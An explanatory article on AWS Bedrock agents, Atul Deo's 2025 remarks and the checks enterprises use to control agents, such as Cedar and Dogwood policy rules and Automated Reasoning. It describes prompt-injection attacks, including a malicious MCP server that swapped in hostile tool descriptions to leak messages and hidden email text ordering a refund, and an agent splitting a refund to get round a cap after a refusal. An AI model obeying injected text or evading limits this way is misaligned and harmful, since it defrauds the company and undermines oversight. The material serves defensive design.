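# Atul Deo on Amazon Bedrock agents and how enterprises control them

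## Who Atul Deo is and what he has said about agents

Atul Deo is an executive at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. He has led Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which companies use AI models from several developers and build applications on them. Those applications include agents, in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal that a person has set. Deo's fullest published remarks about agents appeared in July 2025 in *Exclusive with Amazon Bedrock chief Atul Deo* (2025), an article on the technology news site SiliconANGLE. The article predicts that agents will take on business tasks that last minutes, hours or even days, but that companies will deploy them only if they are affordable, if something checks their output and if people can audit what they did. Part of this account is in Deo's own words and part is in the reporter's,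 which matters because Deo has said little else in public on the subject.

Deo joined Amazon's corporate development team in 2014 and moved to AWS machine learning in 2018 as a product leader, according to *Atul Deo*, an undated profile by the podcast TWIML. He helped launch the speech-transcription service Amazon Transcribe and the coding assistant CodeWhisperer, and by July 2023 he was general manager of Bedrock. SiliconANGLE's *Model mashups and AI agents* (July 11, 2025) gave his title as director of product for Bedrock; two days later the same outlet called him head of Bedrock and of generative AI at AWS. The broader title is probably imprecise, because Deo was not the only executive involved in running the service. Vasi Philomin, a vice president who helped oversee Bedrock, had left in June, and another vice president, Rajesh Sheth, had taken over some of his duties, as CP24 (2025)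 reported. The last dated accounts of Deo in the job are from July 2025, and it is uncertain whether he still held it in December 2026.

### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop, whereas a simple chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The model receives a goal, drafts a plan and names the first action, usually a call to a tool, meaning any outside function such as a database query, a payment or an email. Ordinary software around the model runs that call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then either outputs another tool call or writes a final answer and stops. The model only produces text, so the surrounding software makes any changes to a company's systems and is the natural place to check or record requests.

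In an example from AWS documentation, a user asks for a sales report to be shared with the finance team. The model breaks the request into steps. It might call a function that fetches the sales figures, use the results to write the report, and then call a second function that sends it. If the first call returns an error, the model can read it and try something else, which a fixed script could do only if a programmer had foreseen the failure. Engineers call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, because the model alternates between written reasoning and actions.

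Bedrock Agents, the agent-building feature that AWS added to Bedrock in 2023, supplies the loop ready-made. The developer provides instructions in plain language, a list of the functions that the agent may call, and a connection to company data. The sample instruction in AWS's *Agents for Amazon Bedrock* tells the model that it is an insurance agent who processes open claims. Bedrock combines these pieces into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The part of the prompt that governs planning holds a short-term memory, descriptions of the available actions and data sources, and a few worked examples of how to break down a problem, according to AWS's *Agents for Amazon Bedrock is now available with improved control of orchestration*. Company data enters through retrieval augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the company's documents for passages relevant to the request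 and gives them to the model.

The advice AWS gave developers with the same announcement offers a fair idea of what these agents could do at the time. AWS told them to build a separate agent for each focused task and give it three to five functions, each with only a couple of inputs. It also told them to validate every function call exhaustively, since a model might invent the inputs.

### From Bedrock Agents to AgentCore

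AWS previewed the feature, then called Agents for Amazon Bedrock, at its New York summit on July 26, 2023 (covered in Futurum Group's *Next-Generation Compute*), and made it generally available that November. At its annual re:Invent conference in December 2024, Amazon announced multi-agent collaboration, which lets a developer divide a complex job among several specialized agents (Amazon, 2024). AWS made multi-agent collaboration generally available in 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock announces general availability of multi-agent collaboration*).

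AgentCore, a set of services for running, connecting and controlling agents, followed on July 16, 2025, three days after SiliconANGLE's long article on Deo. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now available in preview* (2025), AWS stressed that the services work with any model, inside or outside Bedrock, and with any open-source framework (a code library for building agents). Bedrock Agents had offered customers AWS's own loop, while AgentCore let them bring a loop they had written themselves and rent the computing sessions, memory, identity and monitoring it needs to run safely. AWS announced the full release that October in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025).

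AWS renamed Bedrock Agents "Bedrock Agents Classic" and closed it to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. Existing agents keep working and AWS has not planned an end date, but it will not add features and has frozen the list of models that the service can use. AWS recommends moving to the newer AgentCore, but AgentCore's ready-made version of the loop has only limited support for multi-agent collaboration, so customers who want full support must write their own code.

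Two later products have names that are easy to confuse with Bedrock Agents, the product Deo was managing when he first spoke about agents in 2023. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) introduced Bedrock Managed Agents, which is powered by OpenAI's technology. On December 2, 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) introduced Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock.

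### His remarks in 2023

Deo's earliest known comment on agents comes from the summit where AWS unveiled them. In *Top 5 Announcements from the AWS Summit*, the analyst Kerravala (2023) asked him about early uses, and Deo answered that the common ones revolved around "improving Q&A for enterprise employees". He reasoned that an employee's question rarely has a ready-made answer because so much depends on who is asking, so a conventional bot needs a lot of back and forth. An agent could fetch the relevant context when the question is asked and use it to write the correct answer.

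This is a modest use of the technology. An agent that looks up an employee's leave balance before answering a question about holidays makes a tool call but changes nothing, and the worst result is a wrong answer that a person may notice. AWS's marketing, which typically used retail orders and insurance claims as examples, was more ambitious than Deo's description of what customers were doing. His description is a useful baseline for what he said two years later.

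He gave at least three long podcast interviews around this time, and the published summaries and excerpts hardly mention agents. The summary of TWIML's *The Enterprise LLM Landscape with Atul Deo* (2023), an episode sponsored by AWS and released five days after the summit, covers pre-trained models, hallucination (a model's confident false statements) and RAG. The chapter list for his Eye on AI interview includes coding assistants and the shortage of AI chips but has no chapter on agents. In the excerpts Kinsella published from a November 2023 conversation, *Amazon Bedrock GM Talks Generative AI Model Choice*, Deo explained why Bedrock sells other companies' models alongside Amazon's. He argued that no one model would be best for everything and that customers would want different models for different purposes. By 2025 he had extended the argument to agents.

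### The July 2025 interviews

Both SiliconANGLE articles come from the outlet's coverage of an AWS leadership event, and both mix quotation with the reporter's own explanation, so not every claim in them is Deo's. Even the quotations may not be exact. The July 11 article quotes Deo praising "some of these cloud models" just before he turns to Amazon's own Nova models, but he may well have said "Claude", the name of Anthropic's models. He was also talking about a product he sells, at an awkward time for it. In early 2025, Bedrock was buggy and customers sometimes waited weeks for computing capacity, according to people who spoke to The Information for *How Six AWS Engineers Rebuilt Bedrock to Challenge Microsoft*. Neither SiliconANGLE article mentions these problems.

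On July 11 Deo made two points about agents that are clearly his own. The first was that models which follow instructions well "make a huge difference in the entire workflow". This matters because, in a loop, an early misreading passes into every later step. The second was a prediction that customers would increasingly combine several models in one workflow. He pointed out that RAG already did this, using one model to search documents and another to write the answer. He also spoke about the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that agents use to find tools and data.

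In the July 13 article, Deo said that models improve every few weeks, but "customers won't deploy them unless the economics pencil out". He was talking about models. The reporter applied his point to agents, calling cost discipline the prerequisite for them.

The step from models to agents is reasonable because the loop multiplies the bill. Companies pay for models by the token, a unit of text often shorter than a word, and an agent typically resends its instructions and accumulated history to the model at every turn of the loop. If the instructions take 3,000 tokens, each turn adds 500 more, and the job needs 20 turns, the model processes 20 × 3,000 = 60,000 tokens of instructions and 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 95,000 tokens of history. The total is 155,000 tokens, compared with roughly 3,000 for a single question and answer.

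Deo listed four ways to bring the bill down, as SiliconANGLE reported:

- Prompt caching stores the long, repeated part of a prompt so that the customer does not pay full price for it each time. AWS puts the saving at up to 90%. In the example above, a 90% discount on the repeated instructions alone would cut the input bill by about a third, and caching the history as well would cut it further.
- Prompt routing sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model.
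- Distillation trains a small model on a large one's answers. A customer supplies 30 or 40 sample prompts, Deo explained in the July 11 interview, and AWS generates about ten times as many from them for the large model to answer.
- Batch processing handles requests overnight at half price. It is of little use inside an agent's loop, where each call has to wait for the result of the one before.

AWS was still selling Bedrock on price at the end of 2026. Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, reports that on December 1 it announced new spending controls and a new form of routing, arguing that not every task needs a frontier model. The routing can cut the cost of running models by up to 50% compared with sending every request to the strongest one, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026). In August of that year, Ryan Ries of Mission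 Cloud, a consultancy that moves customers onto AWS, told Haranas (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock ‘Economics’ And AWS Cost Savings Fueling AI Workloads*, that "the economics behind Bedrock matter". These statements fit Deo's claim, but they come from people with the same thing to sell. They don't show whether price is what holds agents back, or whether companies would hesitate over a cheap agent that they did not trust. The price of a token is also not quite the right measure, because a cheap model that fails and has to retry can cost more per finished task than an expensive one that gets it right.

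SiliconANGLE gave two examples as evidence that agents already worked. In the first, a mortgage startup was using Bedrock agents to collect documents, scan them for errors and take borrowers through underwriting (the lender's assessment of whether to make the loan) "in days instead of weeks", as Deo put it. In the second, which the reporter described without quoting anyone, real-estate firms had cut the time to sell a property from three months to two weeks by using similar agents for the checks that precede a sale. The article doesn't name the companies or give the number of loans or sales, the error rate, or how much work people still did. A keynote at re:Invent the previous December had also presented mortgage lending as a use for agents (SiliconANGLE, 2024), but nothing connects that presentation with the startup Deo described.

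If Deo's account is accurate, the agents in the mortgage case do work with much higher stakes than answering employees' questions. They handle documents on which a loan depends, and a borrower could lose a house because of a mistake. But the gain Deo reported is in speed, and faster decisions may be worse.

The reporter wrote of tasks lasting days, but when AgentCore became generally available three months later, a single session could run for at most eight hours, as AWSInsider (2025) reported. An agent can still serve a process that takes a week, such as a mortgage application, because much of that time is spent waiting for people to send things, and the software can stop and resume.

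The reporter credited the progress to models that could revise their own answers and to multi-agent collaboration. Deo compared a group of agents to a project team. He said that AWS had used formal methods for years to validate permissions, and the reporter added that it was now applying them to language. Deo conceded that important auditing tools were still missing.

Deo's boldest prediction was that there will be "multibillion-dollar companies powered by a single individual", which he called "a matter of when, not if". He gave no date, so the prediction can never be proved wrong, and he did not say whether such a company could use contractors or outside firms. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with his concern about auditing. A company that size takes a great many actions a day, and if agents take nearly all of them, one person can review only a tiny share. The founder would have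 to rely on automatic limits and on records that someone reads afterward, and Deo had just described these tools as unfinished.

Deo has made no known public remarks about AgentCore, although AWS announced it within days of these interviews. He also made no known public remarks about agents in 2026. Another AWS executive announced AgentCore in a keynote and then spoke to Fortune (2025), and Ben Schreiner, AWS's head of AI and modern data strategy, explained it to SiliconANGLE (2025).

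## How an agent's work is made reliable

In July 2025 Deo said that models which follow instructions well improve the entire workflow, and he compared a group of specialized agents to a project team. He also told SiliconANGLE that month that AWS had "used formal methods to validate permissions for years". Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that software, or a set of rules, behaves as its designers intended. Better models, division of labor and mathematical checks are all ways to deal with small errors that accumulate over a long task.

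### Why long tasks fail

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and nothing repairs them, it completes n steps without an error with probability p^n. Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore raises the success rate on a 20-step task from 0.95^20 ≈ 36% to 0.99^20 ≈ 82%. This makes Deo's remark about following instructions plausible, because an improvement that someone asking a chatbot single questions might hardly notice can more than double an agent's success rate on long tasks.

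A check can have the same effect as a better model. If it catches and repairs 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and success rises from 36% to 82%.

The formula leaves out several factors. Errors often share a cause. For example, a model that misreads a loan amount at the start will probably use the wrong amount at every later step. For the same average error rate, this concentrates failures in fewer tasks, so more tasks finish without errors than the formula predicts. Agents also recover from some errors by trying again. Some steps matter more than others. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, cite an analysis of customer-service tasks in which lookup mistakes had little effect, while each wrong change to a database cut the odds of success by more than 90%. Checks take time and money, and they sometimes reject correct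 work.

Some failures come from the service rather than the model's judgment. The Information reported, for example, that bugs in Bedrock gave customers repeated error messages. If 1% of calls to a service fail, about 18% of tasks that need 20 calls will hit at least one failure. These failures are easier to handle than a model's mistakes, because the software around the model can detect an error message and repeat the call, whereas a confident wrong answer looks like a right one. But retrying does little about a shortage of computing capacity, Bedrock's other problem in early 2025. A group of six AWS engineers rebuilt Bedrock, apparently under the name Project Mantle.

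### Agents as a project team

Deo described a project team as "HR, finance, engineering — each agent has a role." In Bedrock, a developer makes one agent the supervisor, attaches others as collaborators and describes each one's responsibilities in plain language. The supervisor plans the work and sends each part to the relevant collaborator. AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of an online mortgage assistant with one collaborator for existing mortgages, one for new applications and one for general questions. The supervisor in that example mostly sorts incoming questions rather than managing a project.

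Dividing the work fits AWS's early advice to keep each agent small and focused. Each agent then has fewer functions to choose from and shorter instructions. But agents have to pass information to each other in messages, and the receiving agent doesn't get whatever a message omits. Human teams have this problem too, but they accept it because their members know different things, whereas agents built on one model all start with the same knowledge.

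The evidence that teams of agents help is mixed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and test, giving each the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On financial analysis, where several agents could gather different information at the same time, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning game set in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. A single agent could craft an item in three short steps, while a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which was instantaneous, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

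WorkBench, which covers common business activities, is the closest of the six tests to the office work Deo had in mind. Teams made little difference on it, with a single agent averaging 62.9% and the best kind of team averaging 66.4%.

Kim and colleagues also found that errors spread more when nobody checked them. Their measure of error amplification estimates, from the tokens in each run's record, how much extra work coordination failures caused. It was 17.2 for agents that worked separately and had their outputs joined at the end, and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

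The study's rule of thumb is that a team stops being worthwhile once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. None of the tests behind it included a customer, so Yang and Shi, of the University of Pennsylvania, tried it on the τ²-bench benchmark. An agent there must follow a company's written policy while talking to a simulated customer, who supplies information bit by bit and may ask for things the policy forbids. The score depends mainly on whether the company's database, or the customer's device in the telecom tasks, ends up in the right state. They compared one agent with a team of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent and a policy advisor, over about 7,950 conversations with six models.

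The team scored 28 percentage points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 44 points. It scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the rule of thumb predicted a gain. When the researchers removed the spending limit in those cases, the team at best matched the other score, using 5.5 times as many tokens. It also didn't measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, which a company would most want a policy advisor to prevent.

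Part of the gap may exist because the team's orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions. About three quarters of its orders to change data were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. They also built each team from copies of one model, so the result doesn't show how well a mixture of models would work, and Deo expected mixtures to become more common. Still, a company with one working agent should want evidence from its own tasks before it replaces that agent with a team.

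Single agents did fairly well on the same benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Flash tried 50 airline tasks three times each. It succeeded in 80.7% of the conversations, and all three times on 74.0% of the tasks. If every task had the same chance of success, the second figure would be 0.807^3, or about 53%. It is higher because the failures cluster in certain tasks. A company can look for those tasks in testing and give them to people. But an agent that fails in nearly one conversation in five is not ready to handle refunds or loans alone.

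Gemini 3 Flash is one of Google's smaller models, and a stronger one would probably score higher. The result may also depend on which model plays the customer. In a study that Yang and Shi cite, changing only that model raised an agent's score from 67.0% to 75.9%. An extra agent may be most useful when checking is its only job. Yang and Shi also cite tests of a verifier that checks the main agent's actions against the conversation. It raised the share of airline tasks completed on all four attempts by 6 to 12 points.

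### Turning a policy into logic

AWS's formal methods can check permissions well because people write permissions in a language with exact rules. Program code also follows exact rules, and AWS still applies formal methods to it. Brooker (2026), in *Project C2*, announced a combination of AI and automated reasoning that finds rare bugs in open-source software. An employee handbook is harder to check because someone first has to decide what its sentences mean.

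Automated Reasoning checks are part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of configurable checks on a model's inputs and outputs. A customer uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into variables and logical rules, which a person can review and correct. One example rule in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* is that full-time employees who have been at the company for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave.

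Suppose an employee writes that she works full-time and has been at the company for 18 months, and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. Several language models independently translate this exchange into logic. The premises are that she works full-time and has 18 months of tenure, and the claim is that she is eligible. If enough of the translations agree, a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas) looks for a case in which the rule and the premises are true but the claim is false. No such case exists, so the service returns the finding "valid", along with the rule that proves it.

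Changing the facts or the answer changes the finding:

| Employee | Chatbot's answer | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Eligible | Valid |
| Full-time, 18 months | Not eligible | Invalid |
| Full-time, 8 months | Eligible | Satisfiable |

The result in the last row, "satisfiable", means that the answer could be true or false under the rules. The rule gives one way to qualify for leave and does not exclude others, so the solver cannot reject the answer. A human reader would assume that someone with eight months' service does not qualify. To get "invalid", the company would need a second rule that makes everyone else ineligible.

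Other findings cover premises that contradict the rules, conflicting translations, and text that is too complex or that the models can't express in the policy's variables. The service only reports findings, so the customer's software has to decide whether to send the answer, have the model rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

The solver can catch mistakes that language models miss. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the AWS research paper on the feature by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the example of a senior who wants to visit a park in low season with $35.40. With the full senior discount, the price after fees and tax is $35.75, so a chatbot answers that the money isn't enough. But the park also sells credits at a discount. Using them reduces the senior discount but brings the total to about $35.34, so the visitor can get in.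 Two Claude models accepted the chatbot's wrong answer, while the solver found the exception.

### What the 99% figure measures

According to SiliconANGLE's article, the verifier refers an answer to a person when confidence is below 99.9%. The reporter gives this number without quoting Deo. The number also fits poorly with how the feature works, because confidence is the share of the translating models that agree. With three models, as in the AWS paper, a 99.9% threshold would require all three to agree, and they could still agree on a wrong translation.

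AWS's own figure is lower, at up to 99%. *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gives it in the title, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes it as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". AWS was still advertising "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026, in its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

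The closest published measurement, in a paper by An and colleagues, does not support the natural reading of that claim. The researchers tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, and the checks wrongly approved an answer in 10 of the 1,689 decisions. The paper defines soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, which gives 1 − 10/1,689 ≈ 99.4%. A checker that never approved anything would score 100% by this measure.

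The checks did much worse on other measures in the same test. They approved 169 of 1,131 correct answers (14.9%), and 10 of the 179 answers they approved were wrong (5.6%). Overall, they gave the right verdict, valid or not valid, 42.4% of the time. A panel of three language-model judges that had to agree approved twice as many correct answers (32.4%), but also three times as many wrong ones.

AWS's defense of this trade-off is reasonable for a bank's chatbot, where a false promise can do real harm and a person can handle the rejected answers, but it is less convincing for checks inside an agent's loop. The checks stopped 98% of the wrong answers, compared with 80% in the earlier calculation, but they also rejected about 85% of the right ones. An agent that waited for a person to review every rejection would get little done. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so checking all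 20 steps of a task would add 100 to 300 seconds.

More answers pass the checks when a language model revises them or people correct the rules. In a trial on real companies' policies, a model rewrote rejected answers using the solver's feedback, and the share of answers found valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. In a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules. The share of correct answers that the checks recognized rose from 25% to 45.5%, and the checks approved no wrong answers. The main test used rules that nobody had corrected, so it may understate what a careful customer would get. But the researchers made many of the test's wrong answers mechanically, by removing or reversing conditions, and real chatbots may make subtler mistakes.

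### Valid answers and wrong actions

The proof is reliable only if the rules and the translation are correct. In the Ryanair study, the software took a broad statement that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but missed exceptions later in the document for cases such as denied boarding. A translation can also get a small detail wrong, such as recording two years of service as 2 instead of 24 in a variable that counts months. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced tools that rewrite a policy until it passes the customer's tests and that clarify ambiguous variables. These tools should save work, but a policy that passes every test can still be wrong about a case nobody tested.

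Some matters fall outside the rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the checks may find the statement valid.

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that even a statement proven correct can mislead, because people routinely draw unsupported conclusions from true statements. For example, a customer who reads "you can change your flight if you pay the fee" will probably assume that there is no free way to change it. The paper suggests having language models look for such misleading implications after the logical check, since these models tend to read statements as people do.

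For an agent, the bigger gap is between what it writes and what it does. The checks don't test whether the premises are true, so an agent that opens the wrong employee's file can produce a valid proof that this other person is eligible for leave. It can also reach the right conclusion and then act on it incorrectly, by approving the leave twice or sending the letter to the wrong address. Preventing these errors takes rules that apply to the tool call itself.

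## How an agent's permissions are set and enforced

Any rule about tool calls depends on how an agent finds its tools and connects to them. In July 2025 Deo praised one method, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), calling it "USB-C for AI". He told SiliconANGLE that MCP "can discover different sources and it doesn't have to be hardwired beforehand", and that it "can maintain state and can be secure". He contrasted it with an ordinary API (application programming interface, the set of requests one program accepts from another), which typically handles each request with no memory of the last.

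The longer SiliconANGLE article also describes MCP as a standard that lets agents "enforce security policies". That wording is the reporter's, and it is stronger than Deo's claim that MCP can be secure. Deo's claim is accurate, but the security of each connection depends on the people who build it.

### What MCP does and what it leaves to developers

MCP is often compared to USB-C, including in the documentation from Anthropic, which created it. A shared standard saves work because companies need fewer connectors. A company that connects 5 agents to 20 systems with custom code may need 100 connectors. With MCP, it needs one client for each agent and one server for each system, or 25 pieces of software.

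An MCP server is a program that offers a system's tools to agents. It sends the agent's software a list of tools, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each, and the software passes the list to the model. The software then sends the model's tool calls to the server. Deo liked that agents can discover tools this way. If the payroll department adds a tool to its server, agents can start using it without anyone rewriting them.

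Deo also singled out the Model Context Protocol for keeping state, which it did at the time. Servers issued a session ID that the agent's software attached to every later request. A year later, on July 28, 2026, the protocol's maintainers removed these sessions so that any copy of a server could handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). AWS promoted the new design, and Swami Sivasubramanian, its vice president of agentic AI, welcomed the change because developers would no longer have to manage sessions.

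Applications can still keep state themselves. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate, a shopping tool returns a basket ID, and the model includes that ID when it adds an item. The model could supply the wrong ID, so the server should check that the basket belongs to the user.

Authorization is optional under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification. Developers who choose it rely on access tokens, which are credentials valid for one server and often for a limited set of operations. The maintainers also tell developers to get a user's consent before an agent calls any tool, but they concede in the MCP overview that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

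In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) was more critical, writing that MCP's adoption has outpaced its security model and that many implementations have no authentication at all. Tool descriptions are another risk because the model reads them. In one demonstration the NSA cites, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent's software to expose the user's messages. To hide the attack, the server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use.

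Discovery at run time therefore widens what a company has to authorize. A reviewer can read and approve a fixed list of ten functions, but with discovery the reviewer also has to decide whom to trust to add or change tools later. Tools that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination. The NSA describes a GitHub connection whose blanket permissions let malicious tools read private code repositories and publish the contents in public ones. The agency advises caution with discovery unless something verifies a tool's origin or checks authorization. Its advice dates from May 2026, before the July revision, which tightened token handling but kept authorization optional.

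### From a fixed list to a check on every call

Bedrock Agents avoided many of these problems by being less flexible. Each agent had a fixed list of functions and an access role, a set of AWS permissions that the service takes on when it runs the agent. According to AWS's *Create a service role for Amazon Bedrock Agents*, the role covers the models the agent uses, the files that describe its functions and the company data it searches. Bedrock needs a separate permission to run the functions, and AWS recommends restricting the role to specific agents.

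These permissions are coarse. They determine whether an agent can call a refund function, but not how large a refund it can give or to whom. A developer who wanted such a limit had to write it into the function.

AgentCore Identity ties an agent's access to a particular user or workload (running software, in this case the agent), so two employees can use the same agent with different permissions. A signed token carries the user's identity and may also contain facts such as a customer's membership tier. The model writes the inputs to a tool call, but AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the model can't alter this token. If a user convinces the model that he is a manager, his token still identifies him as an ordinary employee.

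AWS announced a preview of AgentCore Policy in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). Tool calls pass through AgentCore Gateway, and Policy checks each one against written rules before the tool runs. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the rules can depend on the user's identity and the call's inputs. Policy blocks every call by default, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it.

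Blocking tools by default solves part of the discovery problem. If the company's rules name tools individually, a new tool on a server stays blocked until someone permits it. The Gateway's tool list also omits any tool that the rules would always block, so the model never sees it.

AWS treats the model as untrusted and checks its requests outside the agent, before they reach the tools, because nobody can predict or guarantee a model's decisions. A model may invent a harmful action, or it may mistake text in something the agent reads, such as an email, for an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Telling the model in its prompt to refuse large refunds doesn't solve this, because the same model has to follow that instruction.

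AWS also considered other ways to control agents. Fixed workflows are predictable, but they lack the flexibility that companies use agents for. Checks inside each tool are robust but become hard to audit when a company has many tools. Asking a person to approve every action slows the agent down and tires the person.

### A $1,000 limit on refunds

Customers can write Policy's rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for permissions, or describe them in English and have a model translate them. This rule, adapted from AWS's examples, limits refunds to $1,000:

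```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.refundAmount <= 1000 };
```

The principal is the signed-in user the agent is working for, the action is the tool, and the last line is the condition. If no other rule permits refunds and the agent requests one for $1,500, the Gateway rejects the request because no permission applies. It does this every time, however persuasive the customer was, because the check doesn't involve a model.

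The rule allows a $900 refund to the wrong customer because it covers only the amount. If customers sign in themselves, the company can add a condition requiring the customer number in the call to match the one in the user's token. That won't work if the user is a support worker who deals with hundreds of customers, because the token identifies the worker.

Two $750 refunds for the same order also pass, although they add up to the $1,500 that the Gateway refused. An agent could easily do this, because splitting the refund is an obvious thing to try after a refusal.

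Cedar can't prevent this because it evaluates each request separately. AWS designed it that way so that identical requests always get the same result and software can analyze the rules mathematically. Deo mentioned this kind of formal validation of permissions in 2025.

### Rules on sequences of actions

By August 2026 AWS had added rules that depend on what an agent has already done. In AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, Madhu Parthasarathy, the general manager of AgentCore, explained that they were needed because an agent might place a series of orders that each fall below the approval threshold but together exceed the budget. Customers write the rules in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar, and Policy checks them against a record of the agent's calls in the current session. AWS began keeping state at the Gateway at about the time MCP stopped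 keeping it in the protocol.

Dogwood can express a limit on the total. One rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* adds up an agent's transfers over five minutes, including the one it is requesting, and blocks any transfer that would bring the total to $3,000. A similar rule could forbid refunds that take the total above $1,000. It would allow the first $750 refund but block the second, which would bring the total to $1,500. The rule should total each customer's refunds separately. Otherwise, it might block a legitimate refund to the second customer an agent serves in a session.

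Another of AWS's rules could be adapted to help prevent refunds to the wrong customer. It allows a transfer only to an account that the agent successfully looked up within the past hour. A refund version would require the customer number to match the result of an earlier order lookup. This would block a number that the model had made up or copied incorrectly, but it wouldn't help if the agent had looked up the wrong order.

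Dogwood rules can also require steps in a set order, make an approval valid for only one action, or block a sensitive action for a few minutes after the Gateway has refused another call. This last rule could stop an agent from splitting a refund immediately after a refusal. A rule can also require two approvals, but AWS warns that counting approvals doesn't establish that they came from different people.

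The main weakness is that each record covers only one session, and the software that calls the Gateway chooses the session ID. Two $750 refunds in separate sessions would both pass, whether the customer had opened two chats or a badly written program had started a new session for every call. AWS says such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the rules can look back at most 24 hours. Adding or updating a rule also ends the sessions in progress, and their replacements start with an empty history.

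AgentCore can separately cap each user's usage across all the agents behind a gateway, but those caps apply to requests, tokens and connection time, not dollars. A company that wants a lasting limit on refunds should therefore also set one in its payment system, which can count every refund regardless of session.

Sequence rules are also easier to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats an AWS example in which an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third. The two rules differ by a single word, and both work when the transfers arrive one at a time.

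Cedar's analysis tools can't catch this mistake because they don't work on conditions about past events. InfoQ reports that a set of rules containing such conditions can't be formally analyzed, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Customers have to choose between rules that cover more kinds of misconduct and rules that software can analyze mathematically. For a refund agent, a limit on total refunds is probably worth losing that analysis, provided the company tests the rule with simultaneous requests.

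### Prompt injection and data leaks

Rules about amounts and customer numbers do not examine the meaning of text. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced a way to add checks that do so at the Gateway. Guardrails can check a tool call's inputs and output for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information. A single rule can combine both methods, for example by permitting a transfer only if the total is below a cap and Guardrails finds no account number in the message.

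Suppose a customer's email contains hidden text telling the agent to refund $900 to a stranger's card. Guardrails may detect the attack and block the text before the model reads it. If Guardrails misses it, the $1,000 limit won't stop the $900 refund, but it would stop a $5,000 refund in one call, even with the attack undetected.

Attack detection is probabilistic because the same request can be worded in endless ways. If a filter caught 95% of attempts, and an attacker sent 20 versions with independent chances of success, the probability of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%. The 95% is illustrative, as AWS's announcement gives no detection rate. A filter can also block innocent text, such as a customer's request to "ignore my last message and refund the blue shirt instead", because it contains words that often appear in attacks.

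A company should therefore use Guardrails to reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, and fixed rules to limit the damage from those that get through. It shouldn't give an agent access to something valuable just because a filter screens the agent's input.

### Where enforcement outside the model falls short

The case for checking calls outside the model is strong when a company can state a limit exactly and the call contains the information needed to apply it. A manipulated model can still request a $1,500 refund, but the Gateway will block it, which a prompt instruction can't guarantee.

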